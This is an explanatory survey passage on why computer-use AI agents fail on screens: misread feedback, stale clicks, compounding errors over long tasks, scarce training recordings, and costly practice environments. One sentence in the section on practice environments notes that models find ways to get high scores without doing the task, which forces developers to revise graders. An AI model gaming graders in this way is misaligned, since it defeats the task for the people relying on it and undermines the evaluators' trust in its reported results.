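An agent can click every button accurately and still misread the result. In *AGI Is Coming... Right After AI Learns to Play Wordle*, Shekkizhar and Cosentino (2025) tested OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent on Wordle, which gives players six attempts to guess a five-letter word. After each guess, a letter turns green if it is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and grey if it isn't in the word. The agent won 5.36% of about 200 games.

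The model closed the pop-ups and started the game without difficulty, but it read the colours correctly only 42% of the time after the first guess and 6% after the fifth. Its most common error was reporting a grey letter as yellow or green, and it often concluded that it had won when it hadn't. It could identify colours in simple grids, so it didn't have a general problem recognising colour.

Shekkizhar and Cosentino suspect the mistakes came from how the software divided the image. It cut each screenshot into tiles 512 pixels wide, and the boundaries ran through the middle of the Wordle grid, where the agent made more mistakes than at the edges. They had no access to the model's internals, so they couldn't test the idea. The number of coloured letters also grows with each guess, which could explain the decline in accuracy on its own. OpenAI's newer models use small patches instead of large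 tiles, so this weakness may have disappeared.

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested models from mid-2026 on recordings of office work. It has 2,013 items of two kinds. In 463 of them, the model receives three shuffled screenshots and must put them back in order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model must notice this too. Human reviewers removed any item that did not have exactly one defensible answer.

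The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, got 65.1% of the ordinary sequences right and 65.7% of those with a stray screenshot. Random guessing would get at most 17%. Claude Opus 4.8 spotted the stray screenshot 97.1% of the time but gave a fully correct answer only 51.4% of the time. After setting the stray aside, it had just two screenshots to put in order, and it got the order right 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

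The other 1,550 items show the screen before and after one action, and the model has to work out what the action was. The leading models scored up to 0.96 out of 1 for recognising clicks, about 0.75 for drags and 0.66 for keyboard commands. No model named the exact keys in more than 46.4% of the keyboard items. Recognising a drag was harder than locating it, since the models generally located drags well once they had recognised them.

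Some of this difficulty comes from the software. A saved file may differ from an unsaved one by a single character in the title bar, and copying text to the clipboard may change nothing on the screen. People see the same screen but remember pressing Save. An agent also normally has a record of its own actions. Pillai and colleagues withheld that record, so their scores don't directly measure how often agents fail at work. But the scores suggest that models from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, were unreliable at checking from screenshots alone whether an action had worked.

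### Knowing what a control does

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI Knowledge Bench*, removed the problem of locating controls by marking the relevant part of the screenshot. They wrote 3,483 questions about 292 applications on desktop computers, phones and the web. These are the scores of o3, one of the strongest models they tested:

| What the model had to work out | Score |
|---|---|
| The right order of steps for a task | 95.5% |
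| What a control does | 84.1% |
| The current state of the interface | 83.0% |
| Which screen would follow an action | 76.6% |
| Which type of action caused a change | 76.0% |
| Whether a task was finished | 67.6% |
| The exact details of an action | 60.3% |

The same o3 completed at most 23% of OSWorld tasks by itself. It could put the steps in order almost perfectly and usually knew what a button was for, but it was much weaker at judging the results. One task was to remove the Freeform app from the row of icons on a Mac. Someone had removed a different app, and o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered that the task was complete.

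Missing knowledge does cause some failures. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for computer use, repeatedly tried to add a note to a slide by inserting a comment or a text box, instead of first opening the Notes pane from the View menu. It succeeded once the researchers gave it that instruction. But most of its failures had some other cause, since giving it a plan written by o3 for every OSWorld task raised its success rate only from 24.8% to 30.8%.

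### Encoder or language model?

When a model misreads an image, its encoder may have failed to represent what was there, or its language model may have failed to use that information. Researchers distinguish these failures with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a fact, such as an object's position, from a model's internal vectors. If a probe can recover the fact but the model answers wrongly, the information was present in those vectors.

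*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that probes recovered the positions of points in a chart with 100% accuracy from the encoders of three models, but less accurately from the language models. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports a similar decline in how well a model's vectors separated the objects in an image. Separation improved through the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then fell steeply.

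In 2026, Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often each problem was responsible. They asked two small open models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs, then applied probes to the cases the models got wrong. The probes found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Because probes can be wrong, the researchers also made the objects harder to see and counted how often the probes still reported the evidence. Treating those reports as false alarms gave lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing the models' attention to the relevant part of the image corrected errors twice as often when the probes had found the evidence as when they hadn't.

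*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines 83 cases in which altering an image barely affected a model's answer. Across six models, a classifier using only the encoder's output could tell altered images from originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoders' output therefore contained information about the alterations that the models' answers didn't reflect.

So the view that language models fail to use much of the information the encoder provides has held up in 2026, at least for small open models looking at photographs and charts. But the encoder is also part of the problem. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) discusses experiments in which training the encoder differently, or preserving each patch's row and column, improved spatial reasoning but didn't fix it. Probes also have an advantage over language models, because researchers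 train each probe to extract one fact. A language model may not be able to use that information in the form the encoder provides.

There is less evidence from screenshots, but it supports the same conclusion. *GUI-Actor* trained only the new pointing component and added a small second model to check the candidate locations. This system was about as accurate as the best earlier ones, so the untrained part of the model must already have represented a good deal about where things were. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) describes models that name the right element in their reasoning and then give made-up coordinates for it.

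Neither explanation covers the 9-pixel icon. Shrinking the screenshot may blur an icon that small beyond recognition before the image reaches the encoder. For controls of ordinary size, the bigger problem seems to be how the language model uses the visual information.

### Pokémon FireRed as a test case

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game from 2004, using only raw screenshots. The harness supplied no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools.

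Finishing the game takes many hours of navigating caves and buildings, reading menus and dialogue, and noticing whether a step has moved the character or only bumped it into a wall. A model that misread the screen as often as the Wordle agent did would almost certainly get stuck, so the result is good evidence that a 2026 model can keep track of a changing screen over a very long sequence of actions.

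Playing the game doesn't test grounding, because the player presses a few buttons and never points at anything. The game was made for a display of 240 by 160 pixels, with large characters and text, so it has nothing as small relative to the screen as a 24-pixel icon on a 4K monitor. Fans have been publishing walkthroughs for two decades, and Fable 5 may have learned much of the route from text. Mistakes also do little harm, since a player who loses a battle goes back to a safe place and tries again.

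The game's battles also pause until the player chooses a move, and very little happens elsewhere unless the player presses a button. Fable 5 could take a minute over each screenshot without losing anything, which it couldn't do with a moving pop-up.

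## Why slow loops and small errors defeat long tasks

A person closing a moving pop-up watches both the button and the pointer, correcting their hand until the two meet. Engineers call this closed-loop control. A computer-use agent looks once, clicks a pair of coordinates, and finds out where the click landed only from the next screenshot. If the screen changes while the model is deciding, the click goes to the old position. This part of the agent's difficulty is much like a motor control problem.

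### A click aimed at an old picture

One task in *OSWorld 2.0* asks the agent to open a Paris hotel's booking page on a travel site and select the Deluxe Suite. A promotional pop-up drifts around the screen over the search results, and the agent has to close it before it can choose the hotel. The first screenshot shows the pop-up in the upper right. The agent locates the Close button and clicks there, but the pop-up has moved, and the next screenshot shows it in the lower left. The agent misses again, and the pop-up appears in the middle right. The agent then writes that "the popup keeps reappearing", although the pop-up was never closed.

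The agent could see the button each time. More reasoning wouldn't have helped, because the longer the model thinks, the older its picture of the screen gets. Suppose a pop-up's Close button is 24 pixels wide and the agent aims at its centre. The click succeeds only if the button moves less than 12 pixels before the click arrives. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld. With that delay, the click would miss if the pop-up drifted faster than about 1.8 pixels per second. An agent that can click a button by its label instead of its position avoids the problem, but many programs offer no usable labels.

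Su and colleagues call an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid by the time it is executed. They ran an agent based on MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 100 OSWorld tasks and classed 17.4% of its steps as stale. After 9.6% of steps, the agent took its next screenshot before the program had finished responding. Most harnesses deal with slow programs by pausing for a fixed time after each action, and OSWorld's official scripts set that pause from zero to ten seconds.

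The researchers' remedy, NightWatch, is a small model that monitors the screen while the main model thinks. It can interrupt the main model when a dialog appears, cancel a click if its target is no longer there, or end the pause once the page stops changing. In a colour-matching game, the agent chose the cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch cancelled the click, which would have hit the orange square, and the agent solved the task on its next attempt.

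NightWatch cut stale steps on OSWorld from 17.4% to 8.3%, but the success rate hardly changed (68.0% against 66.3%). Most stale actions on OSWorld's largely static screens were therefore probably harmless or easy to redo. On 49 web tasks with constantly changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, although both figures varied by four or five points between runs. NightWatch can't help when the screen changes faster than the model can respond, because the replacement screenshot also goes out of date.

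Agents can also miss things that appear and vanish between screenshots, such as a brief notification. Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, gave models images from those gaps, transcripts of speech, and the models' own notes on what they had seen. With this help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 82 of 100 tasks, up from 38. About 19 of the 44 additional tasks were due to better-organised prompts rather than to seeing and hearing more.

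The exception was browser games, where the extra input tended to lower scores because processing it delayed each action further. Grok-4, which took 80 to 180 seconds per reply, completed only 25 tasks even with the extra input, while a faster version completed 47.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Even when the screen stays still, a long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, a slip on one step doesn't affect the chance of a slip on any other, and a single slip ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting all *n* steps right is:

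*S* = *p*ⁿ

The more steps a task has, the more chances an agent has to fail, which *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls the textbook picture. Agents took about 30 steps per task on the original OSWorld, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. If every step must be right, an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step would complete 74% of 30-step tasks but only 4% of 318-step tasks.

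Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level *s*:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing a task without error falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, the chance falls to one half after 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up on a short test, lets the agent do tasks ten times as long.

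So far the formula gives no credit for repair. If the agent notices and fixes a fraction *r* of its slips before they do any harm, the chance of an unrepaired slip at each step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), and the formula becomes:

*S* = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

| Reliability per step | Slips repaired | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 74% | 4% |
| 99% | 60% | 89% | 28% |
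| 99% | 80% | 94% | 53% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% | 85% |
| 99.9% | None | 97% | 73% |

Repairing four slips in five would thus raise success on the long task from 4% to 53%, even if the agent slipped just as often.

Real scores fit the formula surprisingly well. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks under strict scoring when it took one action at a time. Those runs averaged 318 steps, which implies 99.4% reliability per step after repairs. The same reliability would give a success rate of 83% on 30-step tasks, and the leading agents scored 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the two sets of tasks differ in much more than length and the 318-step average includes failed runs.

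The 99.4% is different from the share of clicks that are right. On OSWorld-Pro, which scores individual actions, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's clicks moved the work forward. If the model never recovered from a wasted click, that rate would give it about a 10% chance of completing 30 steps, but it completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of tasks. It must recover from most of its wasted clicks, perhaps just by clicking again. The errors that ruin tasks are more likely to be ones the agent doesn't notice.

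### Are the errors independent?

Long tasks are probably hard for models partly because errors can lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with an assigned number, and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. The task required no planning, and almost all the models handled the first word nearly perfectly. But within 15 turns, even the best model in the experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having kept every total correct.

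The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The models became more likely to make new mistakes, even though only errors in adding the latest number counted as mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Today's leading computer-use agents run on reasoning models, so this effect may matter less for them.

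When an agent operates a computer, though, its errors also change the computer's state. If it pastes a table into the wrong document, every later step starts from that mistake, however well the agent reasons. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) argues that an agent has fewer ways to recover as a task goes on, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

Other evidence suggests that the formula is too pessimistic about long tasks. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that this was probably wrong and that the failure rate falls during a task. Agents therefore do better than a constant rate predicts on tasks beyond their 50% time horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

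For an agent with a two-minute horizon, METR's curve gives a success rate of about 3% on a 96-minute task. If the failure rate were constant, the chance of success would halve every two minutes, ending below one in 200 trillion. The decline in the failure rate during a task may partly reflect differences between tasks, since an agent that has got far into a task has probably been given one that suits it. Ord's original analysis also covered research engineering, where the failure rate may behave differently than it does when an agent clicks through a website.

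### Slow steps and unnecessary ones

Every extra step adds time as well as reducing reliability. *OSWorld-Human* reported in 2025 that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job that should take a typical user under 30 seconds. The study timed Agent S2, a leading open-source system, on 37 OSWorld tasks. Planning and reflection, which both require calls to a large model, took 75% to 94% of the time, while mouse and keyboard actions took about 1% to 2%.

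Late steps in a task could take three times as long as early ones because the harness sent the model the task's whole history at every step. If the time per step triples at a steady rate over the task, the whole task takes twice as long as it would at the starting pace.

The study also compared 16 agents with the shortest routes that two graduate students could find. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are never repaired, taking 2.7 times as many steps would cut success on a 30-step task from 74% to 44%. This overstates the harm if many of the extra steps are harmless detours, as seems likely.

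Agents have become much faster since then. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and earned a partial score of 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and earned 65.7%. OpenAI also reports that Astra, with an updated harness, completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task in the full benchmark, so Astra would often finish first, though with more mistakes. It might still miss the pop-up, because an agent can save an hour by filling in a spreadsheet with a script and still take several seconds to click a button it has just seen.

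### Several actions per turn

Agents can also save time by batching several actions into one reply. OSWorld-Human grouped actions whenever one screenshot contained everything the agent needed for all of them. This cut the average spreadsheet task from 13.6 steps to 5.9, and the average Chrome task from 6.8 to 5.0. Grouping saves the fewest steps in programs where actions often open new windows or pop-ups, since the agent has to look at those before going on.

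OSWorld 2.0 tested two Claude models both ways:

| Model | Mode | Actions per task | Turns per task | Strict completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One action per turn | 191 | 191 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Batched | 482 | 103 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One action per turn | 318 | 318 | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Batched | 597 | 161 | 18.2% |

With batching, the models performed about 2 to 2.5 times as many actions in roughly half the turns. Fewer turns mean less time waiting for the model and fewer chances for the screen to change while it is processing.

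Batching leaves the agent without feedback until the batch ends. If the first click opens an unexpected dialog, whatever the agent types next may go into the dialog. At 99% reliability per action, all five actions in a batch succeed 95% of the time. In the remaining cases, the agent may not discover the slip until it has taken further actions. If this lowered the share of slips it repaired from 80% to 60%, its chance of success over 318 steps would fall from 53% to 28%.

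The OSWorld 2.0 results show no such loss. Strict completion rose with batching, though only by a few tasks out of 108, and Opus 4.7's partial score stayed the same. The models may batch mainly when the next few actions are predictable. Batching doesn't help with moving targets, because the picture the model is relying on is even older by the last click in a batch than it was at the first.

### How much agents repair

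OSWorld 2.0 also examines how agents divided their effort among 15 kinds of activity. Recovery and repair together took less than 7% of every model's effort. For Opus 4.7, recovery took under 2% and repair about 3%. Across the models, finding things on the screen took 15.5% and checking results took 9.8%.

Even the best agent left about four-fifths of the tasks incomplete or wrong, too many to justify a small repair budget. On the expense claim, one agent worked for nearly 500 steps and submitted a report with the wrong location for the daily allowance and several images missing. It earned 76% of the credit but failed the task under strict scoring.

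In another task, the agent fills in purchase orders while a manager keeps changing the rules. Partway through, a message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier. Agents often failed to correct orders they had already settled. As with a stale click, the agent relies on outdated information, but here the information is minutes old instead of seconds old.

Harness developers have tried to expose errors sooner. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Huawei that reports whether each action went through. After a successful click or keystroke aimed at a window, it also returns a new screenshot of that window. If it can't bring the right window to the front, it doesn't send the input, so the agent doesn't type into the wrong program. After the same action fails six times in the same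 way, the harness blocks further attempts. The agent can also check a result by reading a saved file from the disk instead of judging by the screen.

With Claude Opus 5, this harness scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent running the same model. The checks on each action may not explain the gap, because the harness also inspects the computer before starting, keeps track of unsaved work and supplies advice about each application. Yu and colleagues also wrote most of its general working rules after seeing agents fail, so the rules may be tailored to this benchmark.

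When the researchers removed the per-action checks, the agent lost two of 49 tasks, neither because of a missing check. The main change was in cost. On tasks in the image editor GIMP, the agent requested 195 screenshots instead of 61, and the estimated cost rose by 57%. Opus 5 evidently checks its work even when the harness doesn't prompt it to, and the harness makes those checks cheaper. One run of each version is too few to show whether the harness's checks also raise the score.

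### Why coding suffers less

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that writes software, yet in early 2025 the time horizon for coding was already about 50 times longer than for operating screens. One difference is that a file normally stays the same while the model thinks, so an edit rarely arrives too late. A single command can also replace dozens of clicks, so a task takes fewer steps.

The larger advantage for coding agents is probably that their mistakes are easier to fix. When a program crashes, the error message often gives the exact line at fault, in text the model can read without interpreting an image. Automated tests can show within seconds that a change has broken something. By contrast, an agent operating a screen may have to infer from two nearly identical screenshots whether a file was saved.

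Mistakes are also easy to undo in code, because version control (software that records every change to a project) can restore an earlier state. Sinha and colleagues consider self-correction promising where mistakes are easy to undo, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* argues that small glitches turn into failed tasks because validation and rollback are lacking. Office programs have an undo command too, but it can't recall a sent email or withdraw a submitted form.

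All this raises *r* in the formula. At 99% reliability per step, an agent that repairs 95% of its slips completes 85% of 318-step tasks, compared with 53% for one that repairs 80%. These repair rates are illustrative, but they show how two agents that slip equally often could have very different horizons.

The running-total experiment also suggests that long sequences are only part of the problem. In 2025, when agents were struggling to double-space a paragraph, GPT-5 could add up more than 2,100 numbers in a single reply and get the right total at least 80% of the time. But the addition task spelled out every step, whereas an agent filing an expense claim has to work out the steps and remember why they matter.

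Coding agents lose much of their advantage when their work affects anything outside the project's files. Deleting customer records with a script may be as hard to reverse as submitting a form, and tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for.

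## Why interface skill came later than reasoning

Small targets, slow loops and unnoticed errors make screens hard for AI models, but they don't fully explain why models learned mathematics and code first. A single wrong step also ruins a long proof, yet models could write proofs before they could reliably file an expense claim. Researchers have attributed the delay to evolution, the variety of software, a shortage of recorded examples, and a shortage of practice tasks that a computer can mark. These explanations imply different speeds at which agents should catch up, so the gains of 2025 and 2026 help us choose between them.

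### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that in perception and movement it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old". He attributed this to evolution. The parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving embody about a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has had far longer to refine the older skills, which feel easy because they mostly work unconsciously. An engineer has to match that refinement, so older skills should be harder to build.

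*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) updated the argument for neural networks. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while recording the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Our genes therefore can't specify those connections, so evolution could only refine the brain's design and the way it learns. By Erdil's estimate, leading AI systems already match or exceed the brain in computing power and learn from much more data, so where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms. Its best algorithms should be for skills that are both old and important for survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. Mathematics is recent and mattered little for either.

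Erdil also explains why we misjudge difficulty. Nearly everyone sees and walks about equally well, so we think of those skills as easy, whereas people differ enormously in mathematical ability. So, as a rule of thumb, the wider the gap between typical people and the best people after equal training, the sooner AI should be able to do the task.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the pattern. A proper test would compare how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for machines. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he argues that researchers instead focus on the tasks that interest them. Soccer, which is easy for people and hard for AI, gets a lot of attention, as does searching the web, which is the reverse. Few researchers discuss tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, or predicting stock prices,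 which is hard for both. Ignoring tasks like those makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites, whether or not they are. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly concludes that the two kinds of difficulty are poorly aligned but not opposite.

Computer-use results support this milder view. On both software and screen tasks, agents generally fail more often at tasks that take people longer, which is the opposite of what the paradox suggests. The choice of tasks can't explain away the gap METR measured in 2025, but Narayanan's criticism is a reason not to treat that gap as an instance of a general law.

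Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec praised worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules, and reasoning about open-ended problems may depend on the older skills. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning greatly improved it around 2012. Most of the ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, and researchers had mainly lacked suitable hardware.

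Even if the evolutionary argument is right about robots, it does not obviously apply to screens, because people did not evolve to use software. It applies only if people operate screens with much older abilities, such as recognising objects and guiding a hand to a target. Designers presumably build interfaces to suit those abilities.

This is plausible for the drifting pop-up, which a person can catch without thinking. It is much less plausible for skipping a confirmation or stopping too soon, the kinds of procedural mistakes that caused most of GPT-5.4's failures on the screen. Erdil's rule of thumb may even suggest the opposite, because people vary a good deal in how well they use computers. The students who tried OSWorld failed more than a quarter of its tasks, which suggests that not everyone has mastered computer use.

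### Every program is different

Yu Su, who studies agents at Ohio State University, named the gap between reasoning and interface skill after Moravec's paradox, but gave different reasons for it than Moravec had. In *Computer Use: Modern Moravec's Paradox* (2025), Su writes that mathematics and code are formal systems with explicit rules, while developers choose the rules for their own websites and applications. GitHub's "issues" are roughly Jira's "tickets" and Trello's "cards". One shop requires customers to log in before paying, while another lets them pay first and create an account later. The screen shows only part of the program, so an agent has to infer the hidden rules from what it sees. Su considers it implausible that any single model could learn all these variations, which also keep changing.

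Users also leave a lot unsaid. Someone ordering groceries knows which brands to buy and when a cheaper one will do, but would find it tedious to write this down. Offices also have procedures that people learn only by working there, such as who must approve a certain kind of purchase. Yu Su doubts that an agent could pick up this knowledge without learning on the job over a long period.

Software projects are idiosyncratic too, which weakens this argument. Every codebase has its own names, structure and hidden assumptions, yet coding agents still improved early. They have the advantage of being able to read the code and run it to see what happens. But a person can get through the checkout on an unfamiliar shop's website by relying on common conventions and trying things, and an agent could in principle do the same.

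MiniMax M3's poor results on unfamiliar Linux desktops suggest that, for some models, interface skill carries over badly to new programs. But *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) reports that adding many demonstrations from Windows and macOS, and a smaller number from Ubuntu, raised a model's success on Ubuntu tasks from 9.8% to 18.5%. The researchers conclude that recordings from a different operating system can help substantially.

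Unstated context also matters. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a calendar test built by Turing, a company that supplies training data. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions named each calendar by its exact identifier, but about 40% of the time when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language.

But unstated context is also a problem for an agent that works through code, which still has to find out which calendar the user means. Mathematics problems usually contain everything needed to solve them, so unstated context helps explain why office work is harder than mathematics. It explains less about why screens are harder than code.

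### Few recordings of people at work

Language models learned to reason partly from the enormous amount of text on the web, which includes proofs, programs and discussions of both. The web also contains many instructions for using software, but few records of people working that match each screen to the click or keystroke that followed. A finished spreadsheet, for example, doesn't show which menus its author opened or which mistakes they undid.

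#### Recording demonstrations

One remedy is to pay people to record their computer use. OpenCUA collected its AgentNet dataset with a program that ran in the background on annotators' own computers, capturing screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. Annotators chose from about 200 applications and websites and were asked for tasks of more than 15 steps.

A raw recording may contain thousands of tiny events, so software merges individual key presses into typed text and a series of wheel movements into one scroll. It then pairs each action with the screen as it looked just before. For clicks, it uses a frame from before the pointer started moving, because a later frame with the pointer already on the button would show where to click.

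The resulting dataset was large for its time, with 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps each, or about 420,000 steps in all. But training on the recorded actions alone worked badly. A model trained this way on about 27,000 demonstrations (more than the team released) completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks.

The team then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain each step, including what had changed on the screen, whether the previous step had been a mistake, and what to do next. With about the same number of demonstrations, a small model trained on these explanations reached 18.5%. A larger model with more data reached 34.8% on OSWorld-Verified. The recordings became much more useful once a model that could already reason had annotated them, so a shortage of recordings can't be the whole explanation.

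#### Inferring actions from video

Tutorial videos are a far larger source, but they don't come with a log of clicks and keystrokes. Researchers recover the actions with an inverse dynamics model, which looks at the screen before and after a change and infers what the person did:

*a*ₜ ≈ *f*(*o*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

Working out which action someone took is much easier than deciding what to do, because the result is already visible. If a "K" appears in a text box, someone probably pressed the K key. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recounts how researchers used this method in 2022 to teach a model to play Minecraft. They trained an inverse dynamics model on a small amount of labelled play, used it to label a huge collection of internet videos, and trained a player on those videos. The player learned to mine diamonds, which takes a long series of steps.

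*Watch and Learn* (2025) trained such a model for computer use on about 600,000 pairs of consecutive screens. The model recognises six kinds of action and gives positions on a scale from 0 to 999, so on a 4K monitor one unit is nearly 4 pixels wide. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. An agent trained only on people's demonstrations completed 9.3% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. Adding the video data raised this to 15.8%, though part of the gain came from extra computation during the test. The best systems had passed 60% by then, so this method, at this scale, can't explain their lead.

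In February 2026, the startup Standard Intelligence reported in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* that it had trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of recordings labelled by contractors, then used it to label 11 million hours of video. The labelling model can look ahead in the video, which helps because it is often impossible to tell that someone copied text until they paste it.

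In the company's own tests, agents trained on inferred actions beat those trained on contractors' recordings at moving the mouse and using controls, but learned typing more slowly, probably because some of the inferred actions were wrong. The company published demonstrations, such as modelling a gear in 3D design software, but no OSWorld score, so the model is hard to compare with other agents.

The shortage was also partly a choice, since companies could have paid for many more recordings earlier if they had prioritized computer use.

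### Practice that a computer can mark

Models also improved at mathematics and code through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, describe the usual method. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, a grader gives each attempt a reward *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and training compares each reward with the group's average:

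*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the average reward and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If two of eight attempts succeed, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is 0.43. Each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. If all eight attempts fail, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing.

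Weak agents therefore learn slowly. If an agent completes a task 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only about a 15% chance of including a success. At 50%, the group is almost certain to include both successes and failures. Computer-use agents started out very weak, so they would have learned little from long tasks even if such tasks had existed.

#### Why mathematics and code came first

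A mathematics exercise needs only a question and an answer to check against. Code needs tests, but programmers have already written many of them. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated process that turned 450,000 proposed changes to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub into 21,336 practice tasks. A model passes a task if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

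A screen task needs an instruction, a working computer in a particular starting state, and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. *CUA-Gym* estimates that an expert needs hours to build one by hand. Developers build imitations of real websites for agents to practise on, because the real ones require logins, limit how often a user can send requests, and can't be reset after each attempt.

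Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. Interviewees told them that mathematics and code came first and that demand was now growing quickly for office tasks such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. A simple copy of a website cost about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like Slack could cost $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000.

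At those prices, 30,000 tasks would cost between $6 million and $60 million. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was around $19 billion, so the largest companies could easily have afforded the tasks. But the interviewees said that managing people and checking quality were the main limits on growth, and one complained that many copied websites were too buggy to be useful. Models also find ways to get a high score without doing the task, so developers have to revise their graders repeatedly.

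Laboratories' priorities probably mattered as well. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that coding environments were still most in demand, although computer use had been a high priority for Anthropic for some time and OpenAI had bought hundreds of copied websites to develop ChatGPT Agent. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories look for work that is both valuable and measurable. Coding met both conditions early, and it is also useful to companies that want AI to help build its successors.

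#### The building boom

Investment in practice environments then grew quickly. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The publication later reported that labs were paying startups to copy applications such as Salesforce and Excel. One of those startups, Fleet, reached a valuation of $750 million, according to Palazzolo's *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data*.

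Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that by October 2026, the training company micro1 planned to spend $1 billion on company data for such environments. The startup Plato pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations.

Researchers also automated the construction, mostly with coding agents. In *CUA-Gym*, one agent sets up the starting state and an example of the finished state. A second agent writes the grading program from the task description, without seeing how the first produced the example. The agents repeat the process until the program distinguishes the two states, and further checks remove unclear or impossible tasks. This produced 32,112 tasks in 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications.

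Other projects followed the same route. *Fara-1.5* (2026) used a coding agent to build six applications, including an email program and a calendar, so that models could practise on tasks that require a login or can't be undone. *MintAct* (2026) used around 16,300 tasks in 3,348 generated desktop and mobile environments. An AI judge decides whether the agent has succeeded, which is easier to set up than a separate grading program for each task but less reliable.

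Another reason interface skill came later is that coding skill probably helped to produce it. Once models could write software well, they could build the environments where agents practise using it.

#### Does the practice work?

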